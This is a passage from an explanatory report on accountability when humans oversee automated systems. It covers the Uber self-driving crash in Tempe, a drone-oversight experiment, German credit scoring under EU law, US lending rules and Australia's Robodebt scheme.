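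The employee differs from an ordinary scapegoat, because someone usually picks a scapegoat, who may have no connection to the harm. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what a system's design does to its operator, whether or not anyone wishes the operator ill. If the office dismissed the employee and gave her queue to the temp, the next wrong refusal would carry his staff number, and the complaint would reach him without the director having to lie or even think about him.

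Some operators deserve the blame they receive. An employee who confirms a refusal out of spite is not a crumple zone, even if the office is glad to blame her. Elish's definition includes the judgement that the blame is misplaced, so it is not enough that an operator was blamed. One also has to find out what she and everyone else involved knew and could have done. The hard cases are those in which both the operator and the people who designed her job were at fault. Blaming her is then fair, but it may be unfair to blame only her.

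### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. Elish discusses the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones*, but the term predates the crash, since she posted a preprint of the article in 2016.

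The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove itself at about 44 mph | Looked down at the bottom of the centre console |
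| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
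| 0.02 | Was travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, but its software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane.

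Uber had also chosen the one-second delay. Its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they had it wait while it checked the danger or the driver took control. The car gave no alert when the wait began. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that second, Uber's design did not let it brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between the two systems' commands.

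### The driver's part and the company's

The car warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact, but she was supposed to be watching the road without waiting for a warning. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Four days after the crash, at about the same time of night, a police officer in dark clothes stood on the road with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the same car towards her could see her from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have noticed her later. Still, Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her, about 350 feet ahead, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

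Vasquez was not paying attention. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. An account in her name was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet drivers use to report problems with the car, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Uber banned phones at the wheel and trained drivers on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. She had driven this route in self-driving mode 73 times.

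Uber had made it easy for a driver to stop watching the road. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each self-driving car, one to watch the road and one to record what the car did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

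Uber had a camera pointed at each driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in the eleven months before the month of the crash, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones and dismissed nine of them, so Uber knew that drivers broke it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings, and the company gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

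People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always gets things right, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB described Vasquez's long periods of looking away as a typical effect of "automation complacency", and found that Uber had neither recognised this danger adequately nor guarded against it. A company should therefore expect some of its drivers to stop paying attention, though this is a better excuse for a driver whose mind wandered than for one who started a television show.

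Herzberg would probably have survived if the driver had been attentive, if Volvo's braking system had been on, or if the car had been running Uber's software from six months later. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the others. In Uber's simulation, the later software braked in time. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests of the Volvo system also found that it could avoid a similar collision or slow the car significantly. Douer and Meyer describe a measure of how near an action came to deciding the outcome. On that measure, the driver's inattention and the company's decision to switch off the brakes would each get a full share of responsibility, and neither would reduce the other's.

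The NTSB names the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It lists Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but few readers will give a contributing factor the same weight as the probable cause.

### What each of them faced

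Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. On 26 March the governor had the state's transport department suspend Uber's permission to test self-driving cars in Arizona. Uber had already stopped testing on public roads everywhere. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off after closing its Tempe operation in May.

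Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported the following March. That month Sheila Sullivan Polk, a county attorney handling the case for the county where the crash happened, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She wanted the police to investigate the driver further. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture.

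Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

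Academic writers have described the company as escaping accountability. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, which classifies ways of combining people and machines, write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form". They are right about criminal liability, but their claim about civil liability is hard to reconcile with the settlement. The settlement does not show that Uber was legally liable, but it does show that the driver did not face the family's claim alone.

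The statement about accountability also goes too far, at least in Bovens's sense of the word. Uber had to explain itself to investigators, who published their findings, and the governor stopped its tests. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and federal law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The governor acted long before the investigators had finished. No single body both heard Uber's full explanation and had the power to punish it, whereas Vasquez faced a court that could have sent her to prison.

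At her sentencing, the prosecutor said that Uber had relied on Vasquez to be "the eyes and ears" of the car and that she had failed in that role, according to the Phoenix station 12News. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television and said that she was monitoring the car's systems. The prosecutor's remark is a clear example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Uber made a questionable choice in relying on one unsupervised person to make up for software that could not recognise a jaywalker, but the prosecutor used that reliance against her.

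Vasquez was partly at fault, though, and Elish's term fits her less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to save the plant. Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the screen that monitored the car. Chiodo and colleagues would allow heavy blame for a person proven to have been seriously negligent, provided that the designers also answer for not having built in checks on that person's behaviour. Streaming a show while supervising a test car in traffic plausibly counts as serious negligence. Elish's term does fit how Arizona assigned criminal blame, because the state prosecuted one careless driver for a crash that several careless decisions had made possible.

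Courts could instead divide liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who had breathed asbestos at several employers and later developed a fatal cancer. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it, so each employer's liability depended on its share of the exposure. This approach may suit cases where a program and a reviewer pass a decision back and forth until nobody can say which of them caused the mistake. Dividing liability by exposure would not help with the Tempe crash, where the car recorded almost everything and the difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each known failure.

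Blame can also fall on people outside the system. Google published the accidents of its self-driving test cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed nearly all of them to human drivers. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions and wondered whether the cars drove so cautiously that the people behind them misjudged what they would do. Uber's records show a similar pattern. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because rear-end collisions are common in city traffic and testing it would require knowing how often ordinary cars on the same streets are hit from behind.

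### Feeling responsible for a drone

Overseers also judge themselves, and how responsible they feel may depend on what the system lets them do. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 people, recruited online, oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flight videos. Thirty seconds into a flight, a problem such as bad weather arose, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

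The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or only one, because a simulated AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. The AI never greyed out the right action, but on the tenth flight the drone crashed whatever the participants did. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they, the AI system and its developer had each been responsible for the crash.

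People who had only one available action felt less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The researchers found no significant difference among the groups with two, four and six actions.

Restricting the overseer's options made the drone safer only when a single option was left. Over the first nine flights, people with one available action chose correctly more often than the rest, as one would expect when that action is the right one. People with two or four options did no better than those with six. In this experiment, then, the design that prevented the most crashes also left the overseer nothing to decide. The researchers ask whether the law should require a human at all in such a system.

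Participants who could choose spread the responsibility between themselves, the AI and its developer. Their ratings of the developer did not change with the number of options. Ratings of the AI differed between the groups with one and six options, though the paper's abstract omits this difference. The researchers are uneasy that people held a program responsible, since most philosophers think only humans can be responsible. An overseer who thinks of the AI as a moral agent may assume it has already weighed the ethics of what it recommends.

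These results have limits. Nobody's parcel or safety was at stake, and the participants were presumably not drone pilots or trained overseers. A professional with months in the job, who could lose it, may feel differently about a crash. The AI also removed bad options without error, which real systems do not. If it had mistakenly left one good and one bad action on the screen, a participant could have had a choice but no reasonable way to oversee the system.

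The study also measured how responsible people felt, as distinct from how responsible they were. On the last flight, no one could have prevented the crash, but people with several buttons felt more responsible for it than people with one, because they did not know that every button led to the same outcome. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices" to keep overseers feeling responsible, and argue that this kind of oversight should not satisfy the law.

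Other people may blame an overseer who had no choice, even if she does not blame herself. Managers at the Israeli cheese factory held an operator fully responsible for obeying an alarm that he had every reason to believe, and participants in the hacking study blamed the person more than the AI that had proposed the crime. Neither study varied how many options the person had. The drone experiment did not measure onlookers' views, or participants' views of the organisation that had assigned them the task. In Tempe, the organisation had the most power to change the operator's job.

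The employee in the benefits office who has only a "confirm" button is in much the same position as the participants with one action. Suppose the office adds a "refer" button, but the investigators who receive the referrals have no time to read them and let every refusal stand after a week. She may now feel more responsible for the claimant who loses his rent money, and her manager can point out that she could have referred him.

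## Credit scoring: whether the score or the loan officer decides

When a German bank's software doesn't produce a clear recommendation on a loan, it refers the application to a specialist called a risk analyst, who typically decides one or two such cases a day. When the recommendation is clear, the employee at the counter usually just passes it on. The score therefore decides some applications and a person decides others, and applicants seldom learn which.

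In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how decisions are made on consumer loans in Germany of up to about one million euros, the point at which banks start to involve more people. They held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer organisations, then 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. They also published a longer account of the research in German, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025).

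### From application to answer

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €15,000 loan to buy a car. She can apply online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser helps her fill in the form. This help can matter a lot, because applicants often hurt their chances by entering their financial details incorrectly.

The bank works out an internal rating from what it already knows about the applicant, such as her income, her spending and the history of her account. It also gets a score from a credit agency, in Germany usually a private company called SCHUFA. The score reflects things like missed payments, credit cards and current loans, and some of the data come from other businesses, such as mobile phone companies.

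The bank's software applies rules to all this and shows a green, red or yellow light. Managers choose the rules and IT staff program them. The people Züger and colleagues interviewed said the software does not use machine learning, so somebody at the bank could in principle read the rule that made an application fail.

A green light means that the adviser should approve the loan, and a red light means that she should refuse it. Züger and colleagues conclude that she has in effect no discretion in either case. The screen does not show the score and the data behind the light by default, and advisers rarely look them up. Someone more senior reviews a red case only if the adviser notices that it is unusual or the customer insists.

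If the light is yellow, the adviser can add a recommendation, but the risk analyst decides. The analyst sees the rating along with everything else the bank knows and is free to disregard the rating. One expert in credit risk management insisted that "people make the decisions", because an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. That fairly describes the yellow cases, but on Douer and Meyer's measure, an adviser who follows every red and green light has no share in the red and green decisions, even if her name is on the letter.

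### Many people, and an applicant at the keyboard

Züger and colleagues concluded that lending has no single human in the loop, though they had begun by looking for one person who faced one recommendation. Managers, programmers, auditors and credit agency staff all shape the result before the adviser sees it. Applicants who fill in the form online also do part of the adviser's job.

Züger and colleagues therefore propose a wider definition of a human in the loop, which covers anyone whose role significantly affects the quality of decisions at any point in the system's life. It includes the manager who chose the rules, whom Crootof and colleagues' definition leaves out because it is limited to a single decision. The wider definition would make a poor legal requirement, however, since any bank with a manager would meet it. Züger and colleagues also admit that people can disagree about which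 effects are significant.

Züger and colleagues suggest two changes to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues listed. The first is to widen the resilience role, in which a person takes over when a machine fails. It would also cover a yellow light, when the software is working as intended and hands over a doubtful case. The second is to add a "special case handling" role for a person who recognises that an applicant's situation lies outside what the software can assess, and deals with it another way.

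The new role overlaps with the corrective role but differs in a way that matters for accountability. A person who corrects the software starts from its answer, whereas a bank employee who sets the software aside and processes a loan by hand has to find her own reasons for the decision, which she can then explain to someone else.

The two changes also help different applicants. Software can refer only the cases that its rules mark as doubtful, and managers decide how many those are. If a rule is wrong about an applicant, the software may show a red light instead of marking her case as doubtful, and she then depends on an adviser to notice the mistake.

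### Applicants the form cannot describe

An adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment that would easily cover the ten months until his pension started. The software classed him as having no income. The adviser also recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He did not expect the bank to agree until a colleague said that their situation made sense and told him to do everything manually.

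Online applicants may have no way to explain such things, since many forms have no free-text box. Other advisers described processing cases by hand because the system would not accept the correct information. Human discretion therefore matters most to people with slightly unusual circumstances.

Employees' discretion can also hurt applicants. The same adviser had heard colleagues in the credit department turn down a customer because another borrower in the same line of business had once defaulted. A financial researcher described a bank that would refuse a loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good on paper, though she thought this was more common with mortgages. An applicant might find it easier to contest a written rule than a gut feeling.

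Employees also have reasons to side with the software. Züger and colleagues note that staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from its recommendation. The bank can check only the loans it grants, so it will notice if an employee approves a loan despite a red light and the customer defaults. It will not find out if she refuses a customer who would have repaid. Bad rules can go unnoticed for the same reason. A bank that always refuses people between a job and a pension never sees any of them repay, so the few loans that employees approve against the rule may be its only evidence that the rule is wrong.

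Some staff could not have explained the software to a customer. Several people who used it every day called it AI, while managers said it followed fixed rules. When asked how it produced its recommendations, some interviewees talked about experience or gut feeling. No person or institution understood the whole process.

Züger and colleagues interviewed people about lending but did not watch them at work or count how often they overrode the software. They spoke to consumer and debt counsellors but apparently not to refused applicants. Interviewees who work for banks have some reason to stress how much human judgement counts there. According to the German report, the examples of the retiree, the parents, the missing text box and the refused line of business all come from one man at HypoVereinsbank, who advises business customers. His examples are believable, but they don't show how often advisers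 rescue an application. Züger and colleagues also warn that practice elsewhere in the industry may differ.

### When the score is the decision

A refused applicant may want to know who decided because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

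The word "solely" seems to exempt anyone who can point to a person later in the process. SCHUFA tried this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong.

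SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. It would not tell her which details it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To establish the effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that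 banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low.

The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything to OQ under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

Under the CJEU's ruling, SCHUFA can no longer argue that somebody else made the decision. Even if a loan officer reads the file and signs the refusal, the score that SCHUFA sent him may itself be an automated decision. If it is, Article 22 prohibits SCHUFA from producing it unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on credit scores creates a valid exception, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies calculate them. The CJEU sent the case back for that court to decide the question.

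It is less clear whether the ruling also defeats the bank's defence that a person signed. Züger and colleagues take it to mean that a process remains automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. But the CJEU ruled on the agency's score and did not decide whether the bank's refusal also fell under Article 22. A court could sensibly extend the CJEU's reasoning to a bank whose advisers cannot override a red light, since otherwise any bank could escape Article 22 by having an adviser press a button.

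Whether a score counts as an automated decision also depends on how banks use it, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The Wiesbaden court described banks that nearly always follow a low score. Züger and colleagues' interviewees described banks that rely mainly on their own data, though the SCHUFA score still significantly influences the recommendation. The same score might be an automated decision at one bank and a piece of information at another, so SCHUFA would need to know how each bank uses its scores to determine which rules it has to follow.

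The bank holds the evidence of whether the score or the loan officer decides, and that evidence is easy to misread. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have read each file and found the same unpaid debts that lowered the score. The bank could test this by giving analysts a sample of files with the score hidden and comparing their decisions. A refused applicant can't run this test, but a data protection authority could press the bank for the results.

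### A €10 phone contract

Even when it is clear who must explain a score, the explanation may be useless or untrue. In the case that led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to conclude that she was not creditworthy.

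The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment to CK. The agency went to court, claiming that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in 2019. Until then it had told her, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. But the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had told CK enough, although it had told her nothing new.

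CK sued again. The court in Vienna noticed that the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, even though the information the agency had sent her, including a score, showed very good credit.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need to understand and check the result. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

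The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not satisfy this right, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If she would have passed after three years at the same address instead of one, for example, the agency could say so.

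A customer who can follow an explanation can rarely check it. CK could understand a sentence about her address without knowing whether it was true, and her first explanation seems to have been false. The CJEU's answer to the trade-secret problem helps, because an agency that wants to protect a secret or other people's data must show the material to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This gives the applicant a forum, in Bovens's sense, that can compare the explanation with the calculation. The process is slow, though, as CK won her case in 2019 and the CJEU did not clarify what she was entitled to until 2025.

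The agency could still explain only its own part. The phone operator knew why it had required a certain level of creditworthiness for a €10-a-month contract, so a customer who thought this unreasonable would have to ask the operator.

### Asking the bank for a person

Both of these cases concerned what a credit agency owes to the person it scores, whereas the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, places duties on the lender. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to turn it into national law and must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026.

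Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The lender then has to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and its decision.

The word "involves" makes this right much harder for a bank to avoid than the one in Article 22. Under Article 22, a bank may be able to argue that a decision was not *solely* automated because a person took part in it. That argument does not work under the directive. The woman who wanted a car loan can ask for a review whether her light was red or yellow, and regardless of who signed the letter.

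The bank has to explain the decision, but it holds only some of the evidence. It knows its own rules and can tell the applicant that her score was too low for the amount she wanted, but it may not know why SCHUFA gave her that score. She could ask SCHUFA, which might have to answer under the CJEU's rulings. Banks could spare their customers this second request by requiring agencies to send the main reasons with each score.

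A review also needs someone who can change the result. An adviser who has no discretion over red lights can only repeat the refusal to the customer. Risk analysts have the authority and the knowledge, but they work slowly. If a bank refuses 400 people a week after a red light and one in ten asks for a review, it has 40 reviews a week. An analyst who decides two cases a day gets through ten a week, so the bank would need four analysts for the reviews alone. It might be tempted to give each review less time.

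Züger and colleagues also report one expert's impression that banking supervisors increasingly prefer automated processes to human discretion. A bank might then have a supervisor who wants analysts to follow the rating more closely and customers who want someone to depart from it.

The directive does not cover everything in the German study. It excludes loans secured by a mortgage, so it would probably not have helped the parents on leave. It also excludes loans of more than €100,000, except some for home renovations.

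### Reasons for refusal in the United States

A German financial researcher told Züger and colleagues that banks should at least give refused applicants the most important reasons for the decision, which German law did not then require. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required this of lenders since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a letter, which lawyers call an adverse-action notice, that either gives its specific reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them.

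Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender explaining a denial must name what counted against the applicant, such as missed payments or an income too low for the amount requested. It may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the necessary score or meet its internal standards.

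An American lender must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a score or a loan officer made the decision. The reasons have to come from the stage at which the applicant failed. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone because of a score must name factors that went into the score. If the applicant passed the scoring and a loan officer then turned her down, the lender must name factors the officer considered. The lender therefore has to know whether the score or the officer decided, and should be able to show it.

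American law treats credit agencies very differently from the way the CJEU does. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it. It must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. OQ's refusal letter would thus have included the argument that the CJEU rejected. It would also have given her the score that the lender used and the main factors that lowered it, and she could have obtained a free copy of her report and disputed any mistakes. Because the lender must pass on this information from the agency, the American rules avoid much of the gap that worried the CJEU.

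Complex models make this duty harder to meet, because a lender may not know which factors led a machine-learning system to refuse someone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex the model is. The Bureau can withdraw its guidance, but only Congress can repeal the requirement to give specific reasons, because it is in the Act itself.

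A specific and accurate reason for refusing a loan can still overlook a relevant fact. An American bank could truthfully tell the man with the severance payment that his income was insufficient for the amount he had requested. If he wrote back that his pension would start in ten months, the Act would not require anyone at the bank to reconsider. A European bank that refused him a car loan after 20 November 2026 would have to let him make that argument and, if he asked, review its decision.

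## Welfare systems: errors spread across many hands

A welfare agency that makes a mistake can stop the money a family lives on or demand back money the family has already spent, whereas a bank that misjudges an applicant usually withholds money she does not yet have. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan used software to do this to large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. Judges, commissioners and members of parliament later tried to work out who was responsible, but seldom found one person whose decision explained the harm.

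### The problem of many hands

Bovens lists four ways around the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, had already rejected two of them for governments: holding the person at the top responsible, and holding the whole organisation responsible. He thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly. His method consists largely of judging officials' excuses that the decision would have gone ahead without them, that they had no choice, or that they did not know.

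Thompson (2014) pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that responsibility depends largely on how the outcome is described. Nobody in our benefits office caused "hardship among claimants", but somebody decided that a shared name was enough for a match, and somebody approved the program without testing it. A manager can also be responsible for a clerk's mistake without having foreseen it, if such mistakes are common and a competent manager should have expected them.

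Even so, Thompson expects that investigators may blame every official fairly and still not account for all the harm. He therefore wants them to separate individual errors from defects in the organisation. Named people would then be appointed to watch for those defects and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to ask if the defects return. He admits that this would involve more people. His overseers would also monitor an organisation, unlike the employee in the benefits office, who monitors a queue of claims.

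### Bugs, scapegoats and sinks

Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that many hands were one of four barriers to accountability in computing, and she wanted software developers to be strictly liable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains the four barriers and applies them to machine learning. Software makes the problem of many hands worse because different teams write different parts of a program, often using code from other companies, and the finished program may depend on other programs.

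Another barrier to accountability is the idea of the "bug". If programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of any large program, nobody has to answer for them. A third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet did cause the death, but people who stop there won't look for whoever fired it. The last barrier is that software companies keep their rights in a program while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what it does.

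Machine learning gives developers another excuse for errors, according to Cooper and colleagues. If tests show that a program for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the 6 per cent they had announced. But leaving in a kind of mistake that was once inevitable becomes negligent when programmers get better tools for finding it.

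Dan Davies proposed the broader idea of an "accountability sink" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). This is an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that breaks the link between the people who make a decision and the people it affects. For example, an airline passenger who has lost her seat complains to a gate attendant who did not make the decision, cannot reverse it and has nobody to pass the complaint to. The attendant would get the blame in Elish's moral crumple zone, but in an accountability sink the blame may reach no one. News of the error doesn't reach anyone either, so such organisations repeat their mistakes.

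If a sink explains a failure, an inquiry should find that the people in charge had not heard about it, whereas if a bug explains it, the inquiry should find that the program did something its designers did not intend.

### Australia takes the caseworker out

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The department compared these reports with the tax office's pay figures, which often covered a whole year. If the two differed, it could divide the tax office's figure equally among the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging.

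Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no work, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes, and people often go on benefits because their pay has fallen.

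Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt left this to recipients, sending them letters that asked them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the program averaged their income and raised a debt. The letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could hardly dispute it. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the department took people out of the process to raise as many debts in a week as it usually raised in a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ.

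The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, judged that at the scheme's outset "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The department later gave staff more to do but kept averaging income, and caseworkers who averaged it by hand would get the same wrong answers as the program. To correct the errors, they would have needed payslips and permission to drop debts.

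Many people knew that something was wrong. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised against the method in 2014. The department raised the need for new legislation with Human Services in January and February 2015. LSJ reported that on 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, signed a document that mentioned a possible change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not explain how the scheme would use averaging, and the royal commission found it misleading.

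Warnings continued after the launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in 2017 with her concerns. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme went on even though members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard recipients' appeals, ruled against averaging in numerous cases. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings and the department did not appeal against them, so a person could win her case without other recipients hearing of it. The royal commission recommended publishing such rulings when they matter to others and having managers consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback.

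The minister for government services put the number of victims at 433,000. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### What the Australian inquiries could do

The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Because of the concession, the court did not need to hear witnesses, so the case settled the law without showing who had known what. The royal commission investigated that question between August 2022 and July 2023, hearing 115 witnesses. It could name people but not punish them, and it referred some to other bodies in a sealed chapter.

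Six of those referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not removing himself fully from that decision (The Conversation, *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*). The NACC began a new investigation in April 2025 and published its report on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people.

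The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses must answer even if the answer incriminates them, and in return a prosecutor cannot use their answers against them. Compelling officials to talk therefore helps a forum establish what each of them did, but makes it harder to punish any of them. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reported that Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by the government without warning in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing".

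The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and paid A$112 million of public money to settle a class action, though not every victim got a share, according to SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, also from public funds, subject to court approval.

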